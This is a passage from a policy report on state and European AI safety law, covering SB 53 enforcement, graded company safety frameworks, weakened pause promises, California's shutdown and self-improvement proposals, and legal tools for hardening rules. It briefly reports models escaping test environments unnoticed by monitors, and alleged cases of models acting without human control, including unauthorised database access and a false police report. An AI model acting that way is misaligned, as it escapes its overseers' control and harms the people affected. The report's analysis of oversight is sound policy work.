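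OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, which it said this model lacked. It conceded that the plan's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. It said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its own experts.

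A court would have had to decide what the plan meant, and then whether the model had an ability that its maker couldn't measure directly. Vague wording helped the company at both stages. The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but wouldn't confirm or deny any investigation.

The caption of the November lawsuit against OpenAI cites California's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. SB 53 could still play a part, because the unfair competition law lets the state sue over conduct that breaks other laws. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. If a court agrees, published commitments will have had legal force, though largely under a law much older than SB 53. The office is seeking an injunction as well as penalties. A court order to change how OpenAI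 tests its models could constrain the company more than SB 53's fines of up to $1 million.

Advocacy groups sued in the same month. Only the Attorney General can enforce SB 53, so the groups relied on the unfair competition law too. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. It cites reports that companies were investigating thousands of cases in which models had acted without human control, including unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. These are allegations, but they suggest that an incident rule limited to deaths, injuries and catastrophes leaves out a lot.

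### How alike the plans are

The most detailed comparison of company plans is SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which grades twelve plans against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. SaferAI's researchers scored each plan from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion, weighted the scores, and averaged them over four areas. METR, the UK AI Security Institute and an industry group had already catalogued what the plans have in common, but without grading them.

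Anthropic's plan scored highest, at 34 percent, just ahead of OpenAI's at 33. Cohere's scored lowest, at 8 percent, and the median was 18. A hypothetical company that matched the best score on each criterion would have scored 54 percent, a figure called the "peer ceiling".

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides, who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
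| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |

The benchmark is deliberately ambitious, so the low scores matter less than the differences between areas. On governance, at least one company usually has a good practice that the rest could copy. Anthropic's plan, for example, describes in detail an executive responsible for risk, while the median plan scores zero on that point. On setting limits, even the best practices taken together earn only 39 percent, so a regulation that combined them would still be weak.

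The scores don't measure whether a plan is good enough. A company could score well for setting a threshold even if it was dangerously high, while a careful company that wrote little down would score badly. Graders also disagree. SaferAI gave Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20, whereas AI Lab Watch, which also looks at practices outside the plans, gave Meta 5 and Google DeepMind 20. SaferAI helped write the plan that ranked third, from the Emirati company G42. The plans date from before SB 53 took effect, so the scores are a baseline for judging the law.

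The plans are most alike in the dangers they cover. Most include at least two of the same four hazards: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Only Google DeepMind's covers all four, and Cohere dismisses the risks from models acting autonomously on the grounds that the evidence is immature. The companies generally promise to test for the dangers they list, and several also let the government test models before release. By June 2026 CAISI had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to CSIS. Those agreements are voluntary and do not obviously result from the state plan laws, but they could give a federal body the common test results that California has no power to demand.

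The plans disagree on what counts as too dangerous and what the company should do then. Every plan scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk the company will accept, and many rely on words like "severe" that nobody can measure. In most, the company "may consider" steps such as a pause. Under several plans, companies judge risk partly by what competitors are doing, so if one company loosens its practices, others could use that to justify loosening theirs.

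Laws and voluntary codes show a similar pattern. CSIS compared nine of them, including six American state bills and the EU code, and found that all nine call for a published safety plan, a risk assessment and measures to reduce the risk. They differ on outside evaluation, deadlines for reporting incidents and which hazards count, and the EU code lists the most hazards. Some of this agreement comes from the companies themselves, since one of the nine is a proposal that Anthropic wrote as a recommendation to legislators. When a state law matches industry practice, the industry may have converged on something sensible, or legislators may have copied what companies were already willing to do.

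### How companies have rewritten their promises

xAI is the clearest documented case of a company loosening its plan. Its draft set specific numerical thresholds, but the final version, released in August 2025, removed them. By then xAI had released its Grok 4 model, whose cybersecurity test results exceeded the draft's thresholds. SaferAI's researchers found other commitments that had weakened without a clear explanation, and they point out that outsiders can't tell a sensible correction from a retreat when a company doesn't publish its reasons.

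OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, allowed it to release only models that scored "medium" or lower on its risk scale once safeguards were in place. The April 2025 version lets it release a model with "high" capability if safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. It also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the overall risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and remain more protective than the competitor.

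Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. The February 2026 version no longer makes that promise unconditionally, and separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that the world could end up less safe if careful developers stopped while others carried on. It also wrote that laws requiring published plans, such as California's, were the kind of result it had hoped to encourage with its policy, but that government action on AI safety had been slow. If Anthropic is right, company plans helped to produce laws that require plans, but Anthropic gave up the unconditional promise to pause, which was the part of its own plan that most resembled a binding limit.

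According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute's latest AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause if their models approached certain danger points. Bommasani and colleagues expected visibility to set off a race to the top, but on pausing, these four leading companies have publicly moved the other way.

SB 53 should at least make such changes easier to follow, since a company must now publish a justification when it materially changes its plan. But this duty covers only the document that legally counts as the plan. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and SaferAI's researchers graded the policy instead because it was more comprehensive. If only the framework counts as Anthropic's plan under SB 53, the company can drop a promise made only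 in the policy without publishing a justification.

Plans do sometimes restrain a company. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI said Astra, a model in development, had reached the "critical" cybersecurity threshold, and that it paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls. OpenAI said the new safeguards had been very costly and had delayed its research. The threshold worked as intended, although the pause came weeks after the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI had strong reasons to look careful. A Google DeepMind employee quoted by The Next Web doubted that such restraint would spread, because only the leading companies are in a position to slow down, and asked whether xAI ever would.

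### What a regulator could require now

Cybersecurity during development is the best candidate for a binding minimum. The Hugging Face attack exposed failures that included an environment that wasn't really isolated and monitoring that missed the escape. A regulator could require developers to have outsiders try to break out of a test environment before running hacking tests in it with the filters off, and to monitor those tests as they run. It could also require them to report any escape within 72 hours, even if it hurts no one.

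OpenAI already wants part of this. In August it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Fortune that such duties would protect OpenAI by burdening smaller rivals. But SB 53 requires safety plans only from developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a rule with the same cutoff would exempt most smaller rivals.

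Governance rules would also be fairly easy to write, because the best plans already contain usable examples. A law could require every large developer to name a senior official responsible for risk and to have its internal auditors check whether staff follow the plan. Seven of the twelve plans scored zero on internal audit. An audit might have caught the monitoring gaps at OpenAI earlier, though it wouldn't make a threshold stricter.

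Most companies accept that biological weapons belong in a plan, so a regulator could require each company to state a measurable threshold and the safeguard that applies above it. But the regulator could not take the threshold itself from what companies have written. In the invented example of five developers, three of the limits could be converted to percentage points, but real plans offer much less to compare. A regulator would need results from a common trial, perhaps through CAISI, before choosing a number.

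Standards for loss of control are harder still to set, apart from the containment rules that also serve cybersecurity. Most plans describe research that a company intends to do rather than safeguards it can apply to a model that deceives its developers. A regulator could require companies to look for deception and report what they find, but it has no proven safeguard to require.

Companies do not even agree that manipulation belongs on the list of risks. No company commits to a process for finding kinds of danger not yet identified, though Coglianese and Crum consider finding them one of the best reasons to have plans. A regulator who wanted to require such a process would have to borrow one from elsewhere, such as Norway's system for learning from offshore near-misses.

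## Whether state and European AI law has become stricter since 2023

Before November 2026, state and European lawmakers had made AI law stricter mostly by turning companies' promises into legal duties and adding people to check whether companies keep them. That month, California officials proposed that the state set its own safety requirements for AI developers and have the power to shut a model down in an emergency. No American state has set such requirements for frontier models.

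The table shows how far each event went towards the four steps that make the law stricter: fixed contents for plans, fixed test methods, fixed risk limits and the power of a public authority to stop a model.

| Date | Event | Steps reached |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 and May 2024 | Companies' voluntary commitments | None |
| September 2024 | Veto of California's SB 1047 | None; the bill had a general risk limit and a route to stopping a model |
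| July 2025 | EU code of practice | Most of the fixed contents |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | Part of the fixed contents |
| December 2025 to March 2026 | New York's RAISE Act, signed and then amended | Part of the fixed contents; the amendment removed a general risk limit |
| 2026 | Illinois's SB 315 | Part of the fixed contents, plus yearly audits |
| August 2026 | Start of EU enforcement | Power to stop a model already on the market |
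| September 2026 | California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | None; they set rules for verifiers and auditors |
| November 2026 | California's proposals | None yet; they would give the state power to take most of the steps |

### Promises and a vetoed bill

In July 2023 seven American companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release and share information about risks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries went further. Each promised to publish a safety framework, to define the level of risk it considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if the company couldn't keep the risk below that level. The last promise is stricter than anything in SB 53, but each company chose its own risk level and no public body could enforce the promise.

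SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, would have given the state that power. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Before training began, a developer would have needed the ability to shut down every copy of the model under its control. From 2026, it would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year and let the Attorney General read the unredacted report on request.

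"Unreasonable risk" is a legal limit, though not a numerical one. Courts would have decided its meaning case by case, and the Attorney General could have asked a court to stop a developer that exceeded it.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he objected that it applied stringent standards based on a model's size without properly considering whether the model was used in a high-risk setting. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, dropped the stringent standards but kept the size test, with the same computing threshold.

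### What the states enacted

SB 53 passed the California Senate 37 to 0. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called its approach "very light-touch". Lawmakers gave up audits and large penalties, raised the revenue cutoff for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

They also added an exemption for risks from information that is already public in substantially the same form. This could weaken the law where it matters most. Much of what someone would need to grow a pathogen is in published papers, and the danger is that a model finds the relevant parts, combines them and corrects the user's mistakes. A company could argue that the exemption covers this help, although a court might find that the combined advice isn't public in substantially the same form.

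Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the bill's weakening to industry lobbying. Despite the concessions, the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, still opposed the bill in September 2025, while Anthropic supported it. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have caught up with the latest amendments.

SB 53 includes a finding that "additional legislation may be needed" if models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, come to pose catastrophic risks (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). This is a reason to cover more companies later, but it doesn't commit the legislature to stricter requirements for the companies already covered.

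New York loosened its limits in March 2026, when an amendment to the RAISE Act removed a ban, similar to the one in SB 1047, on releasing unreasonably risky models. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as all built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

#### Rules for the checkers

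On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two California laws about the people who check AI companies. AB 1405 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a registry of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered people from doing covered audits from then on. SB 813 lets the agency recognise independent verification organisations, outside bodies with the expertise to assess AI systems.

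SB 813 became weaker on its way through the legislature. In July 2026 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) analysed a version that would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety. The commission would have published a minimum standard for complying with state law and an advanced standard for systems that do substantially better. Verifiers would have judged whether a system's level of risk was "appropriate" for its purpose, a judgment that Illinois's auditors don't have to make. Even under that version, a company wouldn't have been liable just for ignoring a published standard.

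The commission seems to have been dropped from the bill before the governor signed it. In his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the result as a "voluntary flexible framework" under the Government Operations Agency, with working groups to help identify safety standards.

The two laws therefore regulate a service that no California frontier developer has to buy, and a company that dislikes what a verifier might find can choose not to hire one. The committee noted in July that California did not require independent audits, and these laws didn't add that requirement. They could still matter a good deal, because a legislature that wants to require audits later won't have to start by deciding who may perform them.

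### The November 2026 recommendations

Nine days after signing those laws, Newsom issued an executive order that revived parts of SB 1047, including the idea of a "kill switch" for dangerous models, according to Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026). The order convened four outside experts: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins University professor who works on AI regulation; Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office; and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who had advised the US AI Safety Institute. The Government Operations Agency worked with them and the Office of Emergency Services, and published an 85-page report on 18 November.

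The Governor of California announced four main recommendations.

**Baseline standards.** The state would set standards that all AI companies must follow. In *What they are saying* (Governor of California, 2026), a collection of reactions, Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, describes this as authority to create mandatory minimum standards. The report therefore recommends giving the state power to set limits but doesn't propose the limits themselves. It would also change who counts as a large developer. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside auditing, welcomed the idea of including companies that spend heavily on AI research, whatever their revenue. SB 53 currently doesn't require a safety plan from a company that has raised billions of dollars but sells almost nothing, even if its models are as capable as its rivals'.

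Companies would have to undergo outside testing and verification during training, development and deployment. According to Woodside, this includes evaluators embedded in the companies. That goes well beyond Illinois's yearly audit, because an evaluator on site could see a test environment fail while the test was running. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI noted that the report lets the legislature decide who selects and pays the verifiers. If each company chooses its own, a verifier who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

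Companies would have to develop verified procedures for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Such an order can stop copies running on a company's own machines, but not copies that have been stolen or released for anyone to download. The state would also need to know which company's model was responsible, which nobody knew in the first days after the Hugging Face attack. The report's proposal to expand incident reporting would help the shutdown power work.

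The state could limit the development and use of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Bullock took this to be a ban, while the governor's office describes it as a power to cap. The difference matters because a ban would set a fixed limit as soon as it became law, while a power to cap would let an agency choose the limit later.

The cap may also be the hardest recommendation to put into practice. AI already does much of the coding at leading companies, so a ban on any AI involvement would stop most of their work. A company might easily satisfy a ban on wholly automated research by having a human approve everything without reading it. A regulator could instead limit how much computing power a company may spend on experiments that no person has reviewed. That would be measurable, but someone would still have to set the limit. AVERI wants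 verifiers to make monitoring progress towards self-improvement their first priority, which makes sense as preparation for setting that limit.

If the legislature enacted all four, California would have a general power to write standards and a power to stop models. Its cap, if an agency used it, would be the first fixed risk limit for frontier AI in any of these regimes.

#### What the next governor and legislature have said

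Newsom leaves office in January, so the decision falls mostly to others. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra called the report "a starting point that I will build on" and said AI companies "do not get to grade their own safety". Becerra promised to move quickly with the legislature on standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and shutdown authority. These promises come close to a full endorsement but do not include the cap on self-improving AI. Becerra said only that further changes would depend on the evidence.

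The commitment is also new. On 18 September, the day Newsom issued the order, neither Becerra nor the Republican candidate, Steve Hilton, would commit to firm AI safety policies, including two requirements Newsom had just called for, according to CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026).

Legislators seem receptive. At an October hearing they questioned AI executives and called for a "comprehensive" set of safeguards (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). On 1 December Newsom said that four lawmakers, whom he did not name, had drafted bills based on the report. Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, points to two relevant proposals, one from Senator Josh Becker to slow the pace of AI development and one from McNerney to set safety standards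 and require evaluations.

Newsom also plans an executive order in the second week of December so that agencies can prepare for laws that have not yet been passed. He would prefer a special session, in which bills can take effect sooner, but a new legislature takes its seats on 7 December and Becerra would probably be the one to call the session. Becerra's spokesperson had not answered a question about this when Wolffe's article appeared.

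### Why the proposals came in 2026

The governor's office cites the recent escapes from test environments and growing concern about AI that builds AI as reasons for the proposals. The first formal evidence from SB 53 can't have played a part, because it is due in January 2027, about six weeks after the proposals. It consists of the Office of Emergency Services' yearly summary of incidents, the Attorney General's summary of whistleblower reports, and the Department of Technology's advice on which developers to cover.

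That doesn't rule out a less visible influence. Officials at the Office of Emergency Services may have read something alarming in companies' confidential summaries and mentioned it when the Government Operations Agency consulted them.

Officials probably learned most from SB 53 through a gap in its reporting duty, which didn't cover the escape of OpenAI's models. The recommendation to expand incident reporting responds directly to that gap. This is a case of a law requiring safety plans leading towards a stricter law, although officials learned from a defect in the first and not, as supporters of such laws expected, from comparing companies' plans.

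Most of the other ideas are older than SB 53. SB 1047 already included a shutdown requirement, outside audits and a role for the Government Operations Agency in writing rules. Early in 2026, months before the escapes, the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) assessed a proposed ballot measure to create an independent California AI Safety Commission with power to regulate frontier companies. Anyone can propose a ballot measure, so the proposal is weak evidence of public support for a stronger regulator.

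Companies also changed their positions. In 2024, Anthropic argued that the law should probably require outside testing eventually, but that nobody yet knew which standards to use, so industry and government should build a prototype first. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted mandatory testing by qualified outsiders and a government power to block or reverse the release of unsafe models, modeled on aviation regulation. He said that once-abstract risks were now "clearly here", a reason that does not depend on states having passed plan laws. OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 1047, backed SB 813 and AB 1405 and asked Congress for mandatory requirements based on what models can do.

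The sequence resembles that of offshore drilling regulation more than that of New York's cybersecurity rule. Incidents made action urgent, and officials turned to ideas lawmakers had already drafted. SB 53 contributed some definitions and a staff at the Office of Emergency Services, but the state could have written most of these proposals without it and very nearly did so in 2024.

There is also little sign that SB 53 held back stricter bills. If it had, their opponents would have argued that California already had a safety law. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group that opposed SB 813 and AB 1405, argued instead that California would be creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. Singer and colleagues, writing a week before the state's report appeared, expected SB 53 to need strengthening on evaluation, incident reporting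 and self-improving AI, three of the areas the state chose.

### From a European code to European standards

The EU's AI Act has from the start let developers use the code of practice to show that they meet their duties only until a harmonised standard exists. A harmonised standard is a technical document that Europe's standards bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, write at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators start by assuming that the company meets the duties the standard covers.

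A company may still choose another method, but it has to persuade the Commission that the method is adequate. This resembles the American data-security rule that lets a company replace encryption with an approved alternative. It would be weaker than a strict requirement but much stricter than a voluntary code.

Harmonised standards are best suited to setting test methods. A standard for biological risk could specify how many people take part in a trial, which laboratory tasks they attempt and how long testers must spend trying to draw out a model's abilities. But a standards committee is poorly suited to deciding how much risk the public should accept, because much of its expertise comes from the companies it would be limiting.

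Work on European AI standards has been slow even for subjects easier than frontier models. The Commission's 2023 request to the standards bodies covered high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but not general-purpose models. The bodies missed the original 2025 deadline. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, largely because companies had no finished standards to follow. A standard for frontier models has to cover less settled science, and work on it comes after the high-risk standards, which are already late.

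If the standards bodies refuse a request or deliver too little, the Commission can write "common specifications" with much the same legal effect as their standards. It can also approve the code of practice and give it general validity throughout the EU, which would extend it beyond the companies that signed it. That could affect Meta, which refused to sign in 2025, and xAI, which signed only the safety chapter.

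Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers, evaluate their models, order them to reduce a risk and, through the Commission, fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The office can begin with private talks and written questions, and the Act doesn't require it to announce either, so outsiders can't easily tell how active it is.

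The EU's law on online platforms gives some idea of the likely pace of enforcement. The Commission's powers over the largest platforms took effect in August 2023. It opened its first formal case, against X, that December and imposed its first fine in December 2025. On that timetable, a first formal case against an AI developer would come around the end of 2026 and a first fine in late 2028.

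## How long the next step may take and which legal provisions force it

If California's new legislature enacts the November proposals quickly, the state could have binding AI standards within two or three years of its plan law taking effect. Most industries that got binding rules after a period of company discretion waited five to nineteen years. Whether such a wait is worthwhile depends on how much harm happens in the meantime, how much better the later rule is, and how likely it is to arrive at all.

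### What a delay costs

A small invented model can show how these three things trade off. It covers ten years, with harm from frontier AI in arbitrary units. The harm is 10 units a year under plans alone, 4 under a binding rule that fits the hazard because officials took time to understand it, and 8 under a rule that officials write too early and never correct.

The early rule therefore costs 80 over the ten years. Starting with plans costs 10 a year for the first T years. After that, with probability p, the plans harden into the well-fitted rule and the yearly loss falls to 4. Otherwise it stays at 10. The expected total is:

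10T + (10 − T) × [4p + 10(1 − p)] = 100 − 6p(10 − T)

With an even chance of hardening after five years, the total is 85, which is worse than the early rule. Requiring plans first is better only if 6p(10 − T) exceeds 20. The table shows how likely hardening has to be, and how much this changes if the early rule is worse than assumed or if officials may correct it.

| Years before plans harden | Early rule costs 8 a year | Early rule costs 9.5 a year | Early rule costs 8 a year, with an even chance that officials fix it after five years |
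|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42% | 10% | 63% |
| 5 | 67% | 17% | 100%, and then only a tie |
| 7 | Never wins | 28% | Never wins |

If the move from plans to binding standards took six and a half years, as it did for New York's financial regulator, it would need at least a 95 percent chance of happening for requiring plans first to be better than an early rule that costs 8 a year.

People who expect plans to lead to binding rules would call 9.5 the more realistic figure. An early limit on biological assistance might rest on a test that measures the wrong thing, and developers would then train their models to pass it. They can also argue for a small T, since California officials proposed state-set standards less than fourteen months after the governor signed SB 53. But those standards are only proposed, and p is still unknown.

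Critics would lower p and raise T, especially for a federal plan law, because ARI expects Congress to take years over any update. But a binding limit written into statute would be just as hard to update, which also makes the "never corrected" case more believable. The critics' best answer is to let an agency write the rule. When the Transportation Security Administration's rushed pipeline order proved a bad fit, the agency replaced it a year later. In the model, the total for an early rule that officials fix after one year is only 44, and starting with plans does better only if they become binding within eight months. This comparison slightly favors the critics, because the agency's fix was to let operators write plans again, under broad aims and with official approval.

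People who want plans to remain the main form of regulation would reject the figure of 10 for the yearly loss under plans. If audits and a capable regulator cut that loss to 7, the total would be 70, and plans would do better than the early rule even if they never became binding standards.

If the hazard is twice as great in the second five years as in the first, with the same total, plans that become binding standards after five years need only a 50 percent probability of doing so, because the better rule is in force during the most dangerous years. If the ratio is reversed, starting with plans can at best match the alternative. A longer horizon also favours waiting. Over twenty years, the required probability for plans that become binding after five falls from 67 to 44 percent.

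I expect the biggest dispute to be over whether an early rule could ever have become law. California's governor vetoed one in 2024. If an early rule has a 30 percent chance of becoming law and the alternative is no law at all, its expected cost is 94, compared with 80 if it were certain to pass. Plans that become binding after five years would then need only a 20 percent chance of doing so to match it.

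### Few rules are built to be revised

To correct an early rule or make a safety-plan law more binding, officials must reopen a decision they have already settled. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for US federal programmes designed to do this. They counted a programme only if it included an advance commitment to reconsider a policy from scratch and arrangements to gather new evidence for that review.

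McCray and colleagues began with 32 reported initiatives. Of these, 19 were at agencies dealing with the environment, health and safety, 4 were at other agencies, and 9 applied across the government. More than half failed a basic check of whether the initiative had happened and had changed anything of substance. Six were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers couldn't confirm that any agency had kept them. In other cases an agency changed its rules without gathering evidence, or gathered evidence and changed nothing. The highway safety agency, for example, published a series of studies on how its past rules had worked, but its staff didn't know of anyone using them to adjust the rules.

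Five programmes were left: air pollution standards, aviation safety, the monitoring of drugs already on sale, and nutrition standards for people and for animals. The share of 5 in 32 doesn't represent American regulation as a whole, because McCray and colleagues found many of their cases by asking lawyers and officials for suggestions, and every case was already a reported attempt at revision. The share among ordinary rules is presumably much lower.

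The air pollution programme is the best precedent for a legal duty to review. In 1977 Congress told EPA to review its health standards for common air pollutants every five years. EPA has often run late, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued and a court ordered it to proceed. But it completed reviews for six pollutants, tightening some standards and relaxing others. The standard for soot and dust changed the most. It first covered all airborne particles, then only those smaller than 10 micrometres, and EPA later added a limit for those under 2.5 as studies showed that smaller particles did more damage.

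The schedule also produced some of the knowledge that the reviews needed, because Congress paid for a ten-year research programme on particles to inform them. McCray and colleagues argue that when a decision is treated as permanent, people have little reason to pay for research that might overturn it. For AI, a fixed date for setting a limit on biological assistance would give laboratories and their funders a reason to run the expensive human trials beforehand.

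Agencies rarely volunteer to revisit their rules, and in the cases McCray and colleagues found, the push came from outside the agency, often from Congress. Officials gave understandable reasons for their reluctance: a rule that may soon change is harder to enforce, reversing a decision looks weak, and the budget for writing rules is already small. So a legislature that wants an AI agency to revisit its rules will probably have to require it in the statute.

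### A ban that takes effect if the agency is late

Missing a deadline usually has few consequences for an agency, and it benefits companies that oppose the rule. Congress changed this for hazardous waste in 1984. EPA had been slow to carry out an earlier waste law, so the Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments banned companies from disposing of untreated hazardous waste on land, one group of wastes at a time, on dates written into the statute. EPA could replace each ban with a standard for treating the waste before disposal. If it missed the date, the ban applied in full, a kind of provision lawyers call a "hammer".

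The first deadline, for certain solvents and wastes containing dioxins, was 8 November 1986, and EPA published its treatment standards for them the day before. The last deadline was 8 May 1990, and the agency signed its final large set of standards that day.

Congress set a softer default for two groups of waste with deadlines in 1988 and 1989. If EPA set no standard for a waste in either group, companies could keep putting it in landfills that met certain technical requirements, provided they certified that no practical treatment was available. EPA left many of these wastes without standards until the full ban approached in 1990. This suggests the severity of the default mattered, although the agency may also have put off the wastes that were hardest to treat.

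The default changes what companies want. A waste producer facing a total ban needs the agency to finish its standard, so industry lobbyists, who would normally push for delay, push for a rule. An AI version might provide that, from January 2029, no large developer may test a model's hacking skills with its safety filters off unless the test environment meets a state containment standard. If the agency hadn't written the standard by then, all such tests would have to stop, so developers would have a strong reason to help write it.

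Deadlines also affect what kind of standard an agency writes. EPA had proposed to base its waste standards partly on estimates of health risk, but its final rule relied on what the best available treatment could achieve. An AI agency in a hurry would probably copy the best company's practice. That could work well for containment, where good practice exists, but badly for limits on dangerous abilities, where companies' own thresholds are a poor guide.

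A default ban also works only if the legislature is willing to let it take effect. Most of the high-risk rules in the EU's AI Act were due to apply in August 2026. Because the technical standards were late, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, moved the dates to December 2027 and August 2028. Companies learned from this that a legislature will move a date if keeping it looks too disruptive. A narrow ban on one risky activity would be easier to keep than a ban on releasing models.

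### Power to write rules, and expiry dates

Delegated power lets an agency write binding rules without going back to the legislature. New York's financial regulator used its general powers this way in 2023 to extend its login requirement to every user. Delegated power allows a next step but doesn't force one, as the long wait for new health-data rules shows. It can also have limits, such as the clause that stopped the government from requiring any particular security measure at chemical plants. In the model, delegated power raises p, while a deadline with a default shortens T. At T = 5, raising p from 40 to 70 percent cuts the expected loss from 88 to 79, slightly below that of the early rule.

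An expiry date forces the legislature to act or let the law lapse. For example, Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which the National Security Agency used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, expired on 1 June 2015. Congress restored it the next day in a new law that ended the bulk collection. It lapsed again in March 2020 because Congress couldn't agree on a renewal.

How much an expiry date achieves depends on who wants the law to continue. Intelligence agencies accepted limits on section 215 of the Patriot Act because they wanted to keep it. AI companies might not mind if a law requiring safety plans lapsed, so an expiry date on that law would give them little reason to accept a stricter replacement. Even with its industry's support, the chemical security programme ended when one senator objected. An expiry date is more useful on something companies want to keep, such as a federal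 limit on state rules. The draft Great American AI Act's bar on state laws would end after three years, and companies would then have to bargain for a renewal.

### The European Commission's fallback power

Article 56(9) of the AI Act allows the Commission to set "common rules" for carrying out the Act's duties on general-purpose models if companies and experts had not finished a code of practice by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. Those duties include assessing and reducing systemic risks.

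The Commission used a similar power in 2022, when it adopted common specifications that set minimum accuracy requirements for high-risk medical laboratory tests, including those that detect HIV and hepatitis. It could build on specifications from 2002. For frontier models, its only earlier text would be the code it had just judged inadequate.

The power has three weaknesses as a way to force a next step:

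- The Commission "may" use it and doesn't have to.
- The Commission judged the present code adequate in August 2025. Finding it inadequate now would mean reversing that judgment, although the amended Article 56(6) does tell the Commission to keep monitoring how well codes work.
- Common rules take the form of implementing acts, and Verfassungsblog (2025), an academic site on constitutional law, points out that these can't amend or supplement the Act itself. A common rule that fixed a test method would look like a way of carrying out the existing duty to assess risk. A company could more easily challenge one that banned releases above a set level of danger.

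The Act originally let the Commission give a code of practice general validity across the EU, but the European Parliament and Council left this power out of the new Article 56(6). Common rules and harmonised standards are now the main ways to set specific requirements for every provider.

### What the AI laws contain

The table shows which of the five provisions each law contains. The section numbers come from the California Legislature's text of SB 53, the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449* (which contains the amended RAISE Act), the Illinois General Assembly's text of SB 315, and the AI Act with its 2026 amendments.

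| Provision | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban if officials miss a deadline | None | None | None | None |
| Delegated power to write rules | § 22757.13(h): only to accept equivalent federal incident-reporting rules | § 1429: rules to carry out the act, possibly with further reporting and publication duties | None; Sec. 17 lets the agency list equivalent federal rules | Arts. 51(3), 52(4), 53(5) and 53(6): which models carry systemic risk, and what developers must document |
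| Review duty | § 22757.14: yearly advice on three definitions, first due by 1 January 2027 | § 1422(7): yearly report with any recommended changes to the act, from 2028 | Sec. 15(g): the same, from 2029 | Art. 112: yearly check of the list of banned practices; wider reviews by August 2028 and August 2029. Art. 56(6): regular monitoring of codes |
| Expiry date | None | None | None | None for the Act; under Art. 97(2), delegated powers last five years and renew unless Parliament or the Council objects |
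| Power to replace an inadequate code | None | None | None | Art. 56(9) |

The disclosure-statement rules in New York (§ 1428) and Illinois (Sec. 18) resemble a default ban, but they penalize delays by companies, not by agencies.

The review duties in the state laws are weaker than EPA's because EPA can revise its air standards itself after reviewing them, while the state reviewers can only recommend changes to the legislature. If California's Department of Technology is late, a court could at most order it to hand in its recommendations. New York's and Illinois's reports can recommend changes to any part of the law, including the plan requirements, but legislators don't have to act on them.

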